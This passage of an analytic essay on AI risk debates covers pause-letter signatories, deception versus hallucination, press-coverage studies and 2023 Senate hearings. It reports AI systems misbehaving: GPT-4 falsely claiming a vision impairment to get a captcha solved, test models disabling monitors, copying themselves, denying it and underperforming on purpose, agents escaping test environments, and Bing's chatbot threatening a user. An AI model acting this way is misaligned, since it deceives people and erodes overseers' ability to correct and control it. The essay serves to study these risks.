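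Struckman and Kupiec found the same mixture among less famous signatories. They sent 143 emails, mostly to the first people on the pause letter, and received 37 contributions, including 21 conversations. Few had expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite disagreeing "with almost every line". Barto worried about badly specified goals, but also about propagandists and about who would retract a chatbot's mistakes the way a good journalist does. Others mentioned people's attachment to chatbots, and one brought up the death in Belgium. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, the two students traced all these fears to companies rapidly releasing systems that even experts did not understand well enough to control.

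The interviewees were early signatories who chose to answer two students, and most had technical backgrounds, so the interviews are little evidence of what historians or linguists thought. But they do show that we can't safely infer a signer's whole theory of what is wrong with AI from a signature. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had noticed this at once, and in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* he described many of the signatories as agreeing "about little else".

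The critics of falsehood were themselves divided. Marcus and Harari signed the open letter alongside people who feared superintelligence, but Bender and Gebru would not, partly because they thought such warnings distracted from present harms. Yet they endorsed the letter's call for watermarking, as they had recommended such measures themselves in 2021. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took a similar position in AI as Normal Technology's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

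### Sydney's threats

Besides declaring its love in February 2023, Bing's chatbot told a user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." Simon Willison took the title of his collection of the chatbot's early failures from that message.

One can read Bing's threat as an ordinary error, because a long, hostile conversation with a machine resembles many stories in which the machine turns nasty. The threat was also false in a plain sense, because Bing could do very little to harm anyone. Microsoft's cap on conversation length fits this reading, since a company might also stop a program from answering questions it tends to get wrong.

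Other people saw misbehaviour. Bing's threats are a small example of the second premise, since Microsoft got something it had not wanted. They are not evidence for the third premise, because the chatbot did nothing to stop Microsoft from changing it, and nobody lost control of Bing by the definition above.

The two readings would diverge if the program could act. A chatbot without access to any files that writes "I will delete your files" has made a false threat. An agent with access might write the same sentence and then run the command that deletes them. It would hardly matter to the owner whether the program meant it or was completing a familiar story.

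### When the lie is the means of escape

In the hospital example, the agent keeps its stockpile by reporting false figures to the auditors. Developers face the same difficulty when they test a model before release by asking it what it did or would do and watching how it behaves. If the model gives false answers that hide a wrong goal, it passes the test and they release it, so the false answers cause the loss of control.

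Testers can look for differences between this kind of deception and hallucination. When a model invented three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, its answers varied at random. A deceptive model's answers would depend on how likely it was to be caught, so it might behave well under observation and badly when nothing suggested it was being watched. Greater knowledge should reduce hallucinations, but it could make deception more effective.

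In Harry Frankfurt's terms, a model that deceived its overseers would be lying, not bullshitting. The complaint that chatbots are indifferent to truth and the fear that they will deceive their overseers therefore can't both be right about the same sentence. Someone who believed in 2023 that language models did not track the truth at all had good reason to dismiss the fear of deception. The evidence that models carry internal signals of whether they are right weakens that reason.

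OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the pause letter cites, had already described a case that fits every diagnosis. Testers were examining whether the model could get things done with human help, and it needed someone to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker it had contacted asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The answer was false, and the model was passing for a person to get past a barrier against machines. However, it deceived a stranger, not the testers, who had set up the task and were watching.

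Officials soon began treating deception as a control problem. In a 2024 security standard quoted by Wasil and Durgin, Chinese officials told companies to be cautious with any model that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They listed these abilities under long-term risks, separately from the rules on forbidden content.

### The evidence by 2026

Since late 2024, several research groups and AI companies have reported that leading models sometimes deceive their overseers in tests. Researchers typically give a model a goal, then let it discover that its developers plan to replace it or have a different goal. Some models then disabled monitoring or tried to copy themselves, and some denied it when questioned. Others deliberately did badly on a test after learning that a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

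Researchers designed these situations to elicit misbehaviour, often instructing the models to pursue the goal at all costs, and many models behaved properly most of the time. Still, a model that disables a monitor has removed a safeguard, even if it was imitating stories about rogue machines, as a sceptic might argue.

The next evidence came from outside such staged tests. Reuters reported that by early December 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked outside systems. These agents crossed limits that their developers had set, but that does not show that they would resist shutdown. An agent might break out because that was the quickest way to finish its task, and still stop when told to.

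This evidence strengthens some parts of the 2023 argument more than others. The objection that language models pursue no goals has lost most of its force because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, whatever one thinks about their minds. LeCun's objection has also weakened, because some models resisted correction in tests although nobody had built in an urge to survive. Gebru and Bender's point about responsibility is unaffected, since companies still decide what to build and release. The fourth premise is the least certain. Agents can get past some barriers, but there is no public case of developers being unable to stop one.

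Experts in late 2025 took both concerns seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years, and let them revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons. The experts rated both false information and "dangerous capabilities" among the five most severe risks. The researchers' description of dangerous capabilities begins with deception and also includes manipulation and the ability of systems to spread by themselves.

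The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if organisations and governments took no further measures. That estimate covers more than loss of control, because the category also includes harm from malicious people and from simple failures. A financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. When the experts assumed that people would take practical precautions, their estimates for dangerous capabilities and false information differed more. They still gave dangerous capabilities more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but put the chance for false information at 10% or less.

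## Whether one worry crowds out another in the press and public opinion

AI experts surveyed in late 2025 could rate both false information and dangerous AI capabilities as severe risks, because the survey let them rate each separately. Newspapers have limited space on their front pages, and readers have limited patience for bad news about computers. If one worry crowds out another, people who warned about chatbots' falsehoods may have unintentionally made the public less alert to loss of control, or warnings about loss of control may have made the public less alert to falsehoods.

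### How to tell displacement from growth

Displacement means that attention to one problem rises at the expense of attention to another. Two problems are complements if attention to both rises together, or if one helps the other onto the agenda. Suppose that a newspaper prints ten articles a month about the risks of AI. A year later its coverage might have changed in either of these ways:

| | Falsehood | Loss of control | Total |
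|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A year later, fixed total | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A year later, growing total | 16 | 14 | 30 |

If the total number of articles stays the same, articles on loss of control have replaced some of those on falsehood, which is displacement. If the total grows, the share of articles about falsehood can fall from 80% to 53% even as readers see twice as many articles about it. In the second case, someone who looks only at shares will report displacement, while someone who looks only at counts will report that attention to one worry increases attention to the other.

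Neither measure is fully reliable, because displacement depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the newspaper would have printed 24 articles on falsehood had nobody warned about loss of control, then the warnings displaced eight, even though the count doubled. If the release of ChatGPT made editors want more AI coverage of every kind, both counts would have risen without either worry helping the other.

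Knowing who is writing helps show whether one worry is displacing another or coverage is growing. It looks like displacement if a columnist who used to write about invented court cases now writes about runaway machines, and like growth if new people take up runaway machines while the columnist carries on as before.

The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu set out the pessimistic theory in a 1992 article, *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, which treated agenda-setting as a zero-sum game. News outlets have limited space and people have limited time, so one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. The rival theory is that total attention can grow, and that related problems draw attention to each other. After a plane crash, for example, newspapers may report near misses that they would otherwise have ignored.

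Both theories could be true of AI. Even if total attention to public issues is fixed, some can shift to AI from taxes or the weather, and every worry about AI can then get more attention at once. A zero-sum theory of whole issues does not predict which of two worries about AI will lose attention.

### The distraction argument

Critics in 2023 mostly complained that talk of extinction was crowding out talk of falsehood, and hardly anyone made the opposite complaint. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from before ChatGPT, participants already feared that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR accused the letter's supporters of ignoring actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

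The scientific journal Nature gave the accusation its most prominent platform, in a June 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial made two complaints. Doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which suits technology companies and raises the risk of a catastrophic war. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. Swoboda and colleagues put this and similar articles into a standard form:

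1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves, it lets AI companies steer the discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write proposals about future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI is causing now.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

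For each effect, they then ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and some of the money could pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral. Their questions are still the right ones, and the critics had mostly not answered them.

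The argument also assumes that technology companies benefit from doomsday talk. Some of their leaders evidently disagreed, because they used the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted attention on current problems instead of speculative ones. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential threats at the Bletchley Park summit. Talking about the distant future can suit a company, but so can dismissing a danger that might lead governments to restrict its most advanced products.

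According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords also made this argument, warning that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe.

### Two replies

The philosopher Huw Price, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, answered *Nature* directly in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers at its seal supplier overruled engineers who had warned about the seals. NASA's management aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated it was nearer 1 in 100.

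Price suggests a much stricter standard for a danger to the whole species. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people might accept. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on those who want to dismiss the danger, and Price does not think Nature's editors have the expertise to meet it.

This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't show that doing so won't draw funding away from research on biased algorithms. Price grants that time and money are finite, and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Others share this position. University of Stuttgart's *New publication* (2024) describes a study that found four main narratives about generative AI, one of which calls for policies that address existential and immediate risks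 together. Price's principle also supports part of the editorial he was attacking. If doomsday talk might speed up an arms race and so make a catastrophic war more likely, that possibility should also have to clear only a low bar to be taken seriously.

The other reply is to check whether work on present harms lost money and attention. If talk of extinction had drawn support away from that work, the groups doing it should have struggled to raise funds after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation, a large American donor, instead increased its support for two of the best known. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly four times as much per year. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, about two-thirds more per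 year.

These grants are evidence against an immediate collapse. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction statement.

### What headlines did to people's worries

The claim that doomsday talk distracts ordinary people is easier to test, because researchers can control what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they could not easily pick a convenient result afterwards.

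The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi of people living in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk.

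If the distraction argument is right about individuals, reading headlines about catastrophe should have made people more worried about it and less worried about present harms. People did become more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms did not fall. The increase suggests that they had read the headlines properly, so inattention is unlikely to explain this result. Even after reading the headlines, people remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

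*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This conclusion is too strong. With so many participants, a large fall in concern would almost certainly have shown up, but a small one might not have. People can also be very worried about two things at once, so measuring their concern about each risk doesn't force them to choose. Agenda-setting researchers usually force a choice by asking for the most important problem facing the country.

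The experiments also fit the question about truth and control only loosely. The immediate harms included bias and unemployment as well as misinformation, so the result is not specifically about falsehood. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction weakens concern about present harms, not whether months of stories about invented court cases made people complacent about loss of control.

Headline experiments are weakest as evidence about legislators. A member of parliament who worries equally about bias and extinction still has to choose a subject for the next hearing, because a committee has limited time and staff. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and advisers for months, while participants in an experiment read a few headlines once. Talk of extinction could therefore change which experts legislators invite or which bills they draft without changing anyone's level of concern.

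*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

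### Campaigners who changed the subject

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should talk about other concerns instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers also drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, even though around 60% said in various polls that they were concerned about losing control of it.

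Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

If those reports caused the rise, a story about one kind of harm made people curious about rules for AI in general, as we would expect if worries about different harms were complements. But the only evidence is that the dates coincide, and searching takes little commitment. Trippenbach and colleagues also work mostly for advocacy groups that want stricter rules, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works. They recommend using everyday harms to build demand for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks, which is nearly the reverse of what Nature suspected.

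### Catastrophe in the Spanish press

For the press, the most detailed count comes from Spain. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 texts that mentioned AI in six Spanish news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched these for the word "riesgo" (risk), discarded passages about other subjects, such as venture capital, and kept 547 statements that identified who or what was in danger:

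| What is at risk | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 27.7% |
| Individuals | 26.5% |
| The economy | 17.9% |
| Social groups | 10.4% |
| Institutions | 8.6% |
| Technological systems and infrastructure | 8.0% |
| The environment | 0.9% |

The top row is broader than loss of control, since it includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns as well as runaway superintelligence. Hallucinations are in the row for technological systems, and impersonation and manipulation are in the row for individuals. The researchers sorted risks by victim, which may help a regulator decide whom to protect but splits the risks in the truth-focused framing across at least four rows.

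The monthly figures are more useful for detecting displacement. García-Orosa and colleagues found peaks of risk coverage in April, May and November 2023. Dividing their counts by the number of articles on AI in each of those months gives this picture:

| | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI | 234 | 316 | 411 |
| Statements on civilisation and humanity | 25 | 31 | 42 |
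| Statements on all other risks | 55 | 38 | 58 |
| Civilisation, per 100 articles | 10.7 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| All other risks, per 100 articles | 23.5 | 12.0 | 14.1 |

In the table, warnings about civilisation rose by six from April to May, the month of the extinction statement, while warnings about all other risks fell by 17, or almost a third. This seems to support Nature, but a rise of six is too small to account for most of that fall, which must have another explanation. By November, when the Bletchley Park summit took place, both counts were higher than in April.

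Warnings about risks to civilisation stayed at about ten per 100 AI articles. Mentions of the other risks became rarer per article, perhaps because newspapers were running more stories about products and companies. The numbers are small and come from three unusual months, but they fit a growing amount of AI coverage better than a fixed amount in which fear of extinction crowded out other worries.

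García-Orosa and colleagues also counted who was speaking. Media and journalists accounted for 28.6% of the voices, governments and regulators for 25.6%, businesses for 21.5%, and academics and other experts for 15.9%. The public and non-governmental organisations each accounted for less than 5%. Business voices appeared 183 times, most often in May (47). Government voices rose from 30 in May to 50 in November.

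The researchers suggest that some technology companies may have promoted existential risk to divert attention and hinder regulation. Their evidence is that critics said so in the articles. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, partly shared this suspicion because he thought companies gained from a feud between people worried about fairness and people worried about extinction. The May peak is consistent with the accusation, but executives also had a lot of other news to comment on that month. If companies did hope to keep regulators out of the conversation, they seem to have failed, judging by the November figures.

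### Danger before and after ChatGPT

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) gathered 5,846 English-language articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the world's most visited free news sites. The articles covered the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. A program labelled the "semantic frames" in every sentence about AI. A semantic frame is the type of situation that a word brings to mind. "Warn", for example, brings to mind a speaker, a listener and a danger. These frames are much smaller than the ones Robert Entman described.

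The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The average number of articles also grew, from 132 a month to 842, so the number with such a frame rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. (The paper's abstract describes the growth in coverage as tenfold, but by these averages it was a little over sixfold.) Frames of warning became three times as common relative to other frames.

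Not all of these articles warned about AI. The list of danger-related frames included crime, weapons and deception, so a story about software that catches fraudsters would count. Two people therefore read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and judged what part AI played in them:

| Sentences in which | First reader, before and after | Second reader, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a source of danger | 35% → 64% | 31% → 67.5% |
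| The threat is very broad or unspecified | 13% → 28% | 16% → 30.5% |

With the vague threats subtracted from the total, specific dangers such as fraud and cheating in exams also became more common, rising from 22% to 36% for the first reader and from 15% to 37% for the second. Vague and specific threats therefore grew together, while sentences in which AI was harmless, or helped to fight some other danger, made up a smaller share.

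Attention to both worries rose, which is weakly consistent with attention to one increasing attention to the other, but ChatGPT could have caused both increases. The study's articles also end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it misses the summer, when the argument over whether one worry distracts from the other was most intense.

### A global count with little about extinction

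Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found far less coverage of catastrophe than the Spanish researchers had. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list every negative effect of AI mentioned in English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The model listed 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles and assigned each to a category. Of the articles, 50.6% mentioned a societal risk, such as lost jobs or political manipulation, 32.9% mentioned a risk to legal rights, and only 7.24% mentioned an existential risk.

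Hallucinations are missing from that ranking. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 1,060 statements that two of them had labelled by hand, and ranked only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples. It found 56% for "information risks", which covers hallucinations and low-quality AI content. In the raw counts, given in an appendix, information risks make up 5.2% of all statements and existential risks 3.5%.

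The instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, a definition apparently copied from the entry for ethical risks. The model still found 95% of the existential examples, so it seems to have relied on the category's name instead.

The hand-labelled sample avoids both problems and allows a rough comparison of the two framings. Of its 1,060 statements, 100 concerned deception or manipulation, 54 information risks, 37 political uses such as election misinformation, and two defamation. Together, these 193 statements, or 18% of the sample, are close to the truth-focused framing. Existential risk, which in this study includes loss of control, accounted for 38 statements, or 3.6%.

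A ratio of five to one counts against the view that extinction took over the news, but it does not show that falsehood crowded out control. If it had, stories about control would have become rarer as stories about falsehood became more common. The study cannot show such a change because it combines almost three years into a single figure.

### Why the counts disagree

The same team's follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers six countries and seems to give a third answer. Depending on the country, misinformation appeared in 15.4% to 21.9% of articles and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 14.4% to 21.4%. These ranges look similar, but the safety category includes both machines that pursue their own goals and software that works badly. In the United States, left-leaning outlets' articles in this category complained about ChatGPT's weak safeguards,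 while right-leaning outlets' articles discussed the end of humankind. Deliberate disinformation is in a separate category, with cyberattacks and weapons.

| Study | What it counted | Closest figure for catastrophe or control | Closest figure for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Orosa and colleagues | Statements with the word "risk" | 27.7% | 8.0%, together with other technical faults |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Articles with a danger-related frame | No separate figure | No separate figure |
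| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Negative effects of AI | 3.5% | 5.2% for hallucinations and poor content |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Articles with a negative effect | 14.4–21.4%, together with plain failures | 15.4–21.9% |

The results depend heavily on how a study counts, as a hypothetical article shows. Its headline is "Experts warn of risk of extinction from AI", and the text then describes a faked photograph of a politician and a chatbot that made up a quotation, without using the word "risk" again. Under the Spanish method, the article would count as one statement, about civilisation. Under the 27-country method, it would count as three negative effects, only one of them existential. Ryazanov and colleagues would record it as one article that mentions danger.

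The choice of keyword probably explains much of the gap between Spain and the rest. "Risk of extinction" and "existential risk" are set phrases, while a journalist describing a chatbot's mistake is more likely to write that it invented something. A search for "risk" will therefore find most warnings about extinction and miss many stories about falsehood. The Spanish category for civilisation is also much broader than the global one for existential risk.

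The period matters as well, because the Spanish texts cover the year of the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit, while the global sample begins 11 months before ChatGPT's release. Country seems to matter less. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European articles in the global sample, which is above average but far below 27.7%. However, that sample included no Spanish outlets, and 43% of the articles the researchers started with came from the United States.

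A proper test of displacement would follow both worries month by month in the same outlets, with categories that separate hallucinations from propaganda and loss of control from war. In the existing counts, fear of extinction did not take over the news as a whole, which makes one version of the distraction argument hard to believe. In Sweden, opinion pieces on short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release. But a worry that takes up little of a year's news can still be prominent in the week when officials decide what to discuss. In Spain, warnings about civilisation were most frequent in May and November 2023, when heads of government and legislators were holding their own meetings about AI.

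## What experts told legislators

Legislative hearings are a good place to check whether discussion of one AI risk displaced discussion of another, because their time is fixed. At two hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in May and July 2023, each senator had seven minutes per round of questions, so time spent on runaway machines left less for court cases invented by chatbots. But the committee also chooses the witnesses, and a subject may go unmentioned only because nobody invited a person likely to raise it.

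Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired this subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. On 16 May they heard Gary Marcus, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. On 25 July they heard the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 8 November the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs heard a philosopher, an economist and a law professor.

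### Marcus's opening statement, passage by passage

Marcus spoke for only a few minutes on 16 May but covered most of the complaints people were then making about chatbots. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the whole session, but it was produced quickly and may contain small errors. The table lists Marcus's main points in order, with the best-fitting diagnosis for each and the senators who raised the same subject that day.

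| Marcus's point | Diagnosis | Senators who raised the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive lies on a huge scale, aimed at elections and markets | False output, made on purpose | Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono, Welch |
| Chatbots that quietly shape opinions | Manipulation | Hawley, Coons |
| A law professor falsely accused of harassment | False output | None by name; Klobuchar and Graham asked about liability |
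| Defendants who dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated | False output, indirectly | None |
| Bad medical advice | False output | Blumenthal, Hawley |
| A chatbot's apparent part in a suicide | Manipulation, or a dangerous product | Coons, in passing |
| A chatbot that coached a supposed 13-year-old to lie to her parents | None of the three | Ossoff, on children's safety in general |
| AutoGPT, a program that acts on the internet by itself | Loss of control, or misuse | None |
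| Criminals who create counterfeit people | Counterfeit person | Blumenthal, Coons |
| Machines that are "difficult to control" | Loss of control | Blumenthal, Kennedy |

On this sorting, six of the ten points belong to the truth-focused framing, two concern control, and two are hard to place. A stricter reader would say that none of the ten is about loss of control. Marcus compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, which do damage because nobody can steer them, but he did not suggest that people couldn't switch them off. He predicted that AutoGPT could have drastic consequences for security, but then turned to what criminals would do with such tools, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

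Marcus told the senators that one of the incidents of 2023 had changed his career. He had expected Microsoft's new chatbot, "Sydney", to invent facts, but he was surprised that the company left it on the market after its conversation with Kevin Roose, since Meta had quickly withdrawn a faulty model of its own. In mid-February he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy. He was alarmed that nobody outside Microsoft could make the company stop offering the chatbot, which is a problem of control over companies, separate from the question of control over machines.

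### What the senators took up in May

At least six of the thirteen senators who spoke raised false content, impersonation or the manipulation of voters. Blumenthal opened with a recording of a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and the draft directed voters to a made-up address.

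Hawley cited research suggesting that language models can predict how people will answer surveys, and asked whether campaigns could use such predictions to steer undecided voters. Marcus replied that the systems might change people's opinions without anyone intending it. As evidence, he pointed the senators to an experiment that had not yet been peer-reviewed, evidently the one by Jakesch and colleagues with the slanted writing assistant.

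Loss of control fared worse, even though Blumenthal read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called "really my biggest nightmare in the long term". Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and that it was probably not unemployment. Altman did not describe any particular way that harm might happen.

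In that exchange, a warning about human extinction became a question about employment within a few seconds. If anything displaced loss of control, it was job loss, which belongs to neither framing. This is probably because senators have voters who fear for their jobs and a long record of legislating about work, so they find it easier to discuss an unfamiliar danger as a version of a familiar one.

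John Kennedy was the only senator to suggest in his own words that AI might "kill all of us". He blamed a possible "berserk wing" of the AI community, so his scenario was closer to misuse or recklessness than to a machine that resists its makers. He asked each witness for two or three specific reforms:

- **Marcus** wanted a safety review before a company releases a product to 100 million people, an agency that could monitor products and recall them, and more research on safety, both short-term and long-term.
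- **Altman** wanted an agency to license the most capable systems, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape, and independent audits.
- **Montgomery** wanted companies to disclose what data they train on and how their models perform, along with strict rules for the riskiest uses.

Marcus and Altman had different fears but proposed similar regulation. Altman told Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for the models of 2023, and that labeling generated images would not require a new agency. But when Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should make a model subject to licensing, Altman first suggested the ability to persuade or manipulate people, and then the ability to help create new biological agents. A legislator worried only about deception could therefore have supported a law that Altman wanted mainly for other reasons.

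According to TechCrunch, the senators concentrated on Altman because he ran one of the most powerful companies in the world and was asking them to regulate it. Marcus was most effective when he interrupted, as he did over Altman's worst fear. The senators did not pursue the idea he introduced from philosophy. Late in the session, he mentioned that Daniel Dennett had sent him the manuscript on "counterfeit people" the night before, and he called the phrase a wonderful metaphor. Blumenthal's next question was about transparency, accountability and limits on use, three principles he had proposed in his opening remarks.

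Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", though he didn't think AI had reached that point yet. Altman agreed that current risks deserved most of the day, but also wanted time to discuss the dangers of more capable systems. Hawley then listed the harms discussed so far. His list covered lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections, but not extinction.

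Hawley also asked whether the signatories of the pause letter had been right. Marcus said he supported it "spiritually, not literally", and would rather pause the release of products to very large numbers of people than pause research. Cory Booker replied that nobody was going to pause because the companies were in a race, and Marcus agreed. Marcus said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were.

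After the hearing, senators sent the witnesses written follow-up questions. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, dated 13 June, Marcus (2023) asked for licensing and watermarking so that people could trace harm back to a company, and for audits covering bias and misinformation. He also thought Congress should consider an age limit for chatbots, since he saw no way to guarantee that they would be safe for teenagers. He proposed that small research projects only have to register, while mass-market products would need a safety case, which is a documented argument that the product is safe. Outside experts would examine it. He did not mention extinction or machines that resist correction in these replies.

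Marcus told the senators that the design of an international agency was above his pay grade, and he wrote that he was not an expert on the structure of regulatory agencies. These disclaimers were consistent with Nathan Ballantyne's advice that scholars be modest outside their own field. But Marcus still recommended both national and international agencies, so his modesty applied only to the details of his proposal.

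### The same subcommittee in July

One piece of evidence from June suggests that a panel of AI researchers would not always have moved the discussion from truth, the outsiders' concern, to control. On 13 June, Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified to a different Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he mentioned existential risk, discrimination and inequality in the opening paragraph, then set them aside to discuss how AI could erode the basic principles on which society runs. His focus was closer to the worries of Dennett and Harari than to the problem of control.

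The July hearing brought a change. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that Blumenthal opened with what people in Connecticut had told him. He said they had focused on the science-fiction image of an out-of-control machine that copied itself and perhaps created diseases. He wanted a new agency that would also fund research into countermeasures, for example against a system that resisted being turned off.

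| | 16 May | 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | A psychologist and two company executives | Two AI researchers and one company executive |
| Blumenthal's opening | A cloned voice, disinformation and lost jobs | A machine out of control, extinction and lost jobs |
| His first question | Should chatbots carry labels showing how accurate they are? | What are the immediate threats to the 2024 election? |
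| Where loss of control came up | A quotation from Altman and a few remarks | All three opening statements and a later round of questions |

The three witnesses did not all emphasise the same danger. Amodei said that bias, loss of privacy and misinformation were already present, that misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and that truly autonomous systems might threaten humanity later. He spent most of his opening statement on misuse. Making a biological weapon involves some steps that people cannot learn from textbooks or a web search, and Anthropic had found that the AI tools of the day could supply some of the missing knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that they might supply all of it within two or three years.

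Amodei's main example fits neither framing, because a terrorist who follows accurate instructions for making a virus has not been deceived, and the AI has done what its user wanted. The example can still support the same laws as worries about loss of control, because testing a model before release might reveal either danger.

Bengio listed discrimination as an immediate risk, disinformation as a growing one, and loss of control over superhuman AI as a greater concern for the future. He asked governments to consider who has access to a powerful system, whether it acts as people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect in the world. These factors apply to deception as well as loss of control. The danger of a program that posts propaganda depends mainly on who has access to it, while a rogue system is dangerous because it is capable, has the wrong aims and can act on them. Bengio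 estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not explain the calculation at the hearing.

Russell had spent a decade on the problem of control, which he described as how to keep power for ever over machines more powerful than people. Yet *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) devoted several pages to chatbot failures. One example came from a medical researcher who had asked ChatGPT about harmful side effects of opioids. It gave figures and four references. Three of the references did not support the figures, and the fourth did not exist. When the researcher pressed it, ChatGPT replied that it had been unable to find the article on Google Scholar. Russell thought this reply was probably invented too, because ChatGPT had no internet access at the time.

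The testimony also mentions the New York lawyers, the accused law professor and the Australian mayor, so the standard incidents reached the Senate again through a specialist in control. Russell connected them to his own subject with an argument about imitation:

1. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing.
2. People choose their words to achieve goals, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them.
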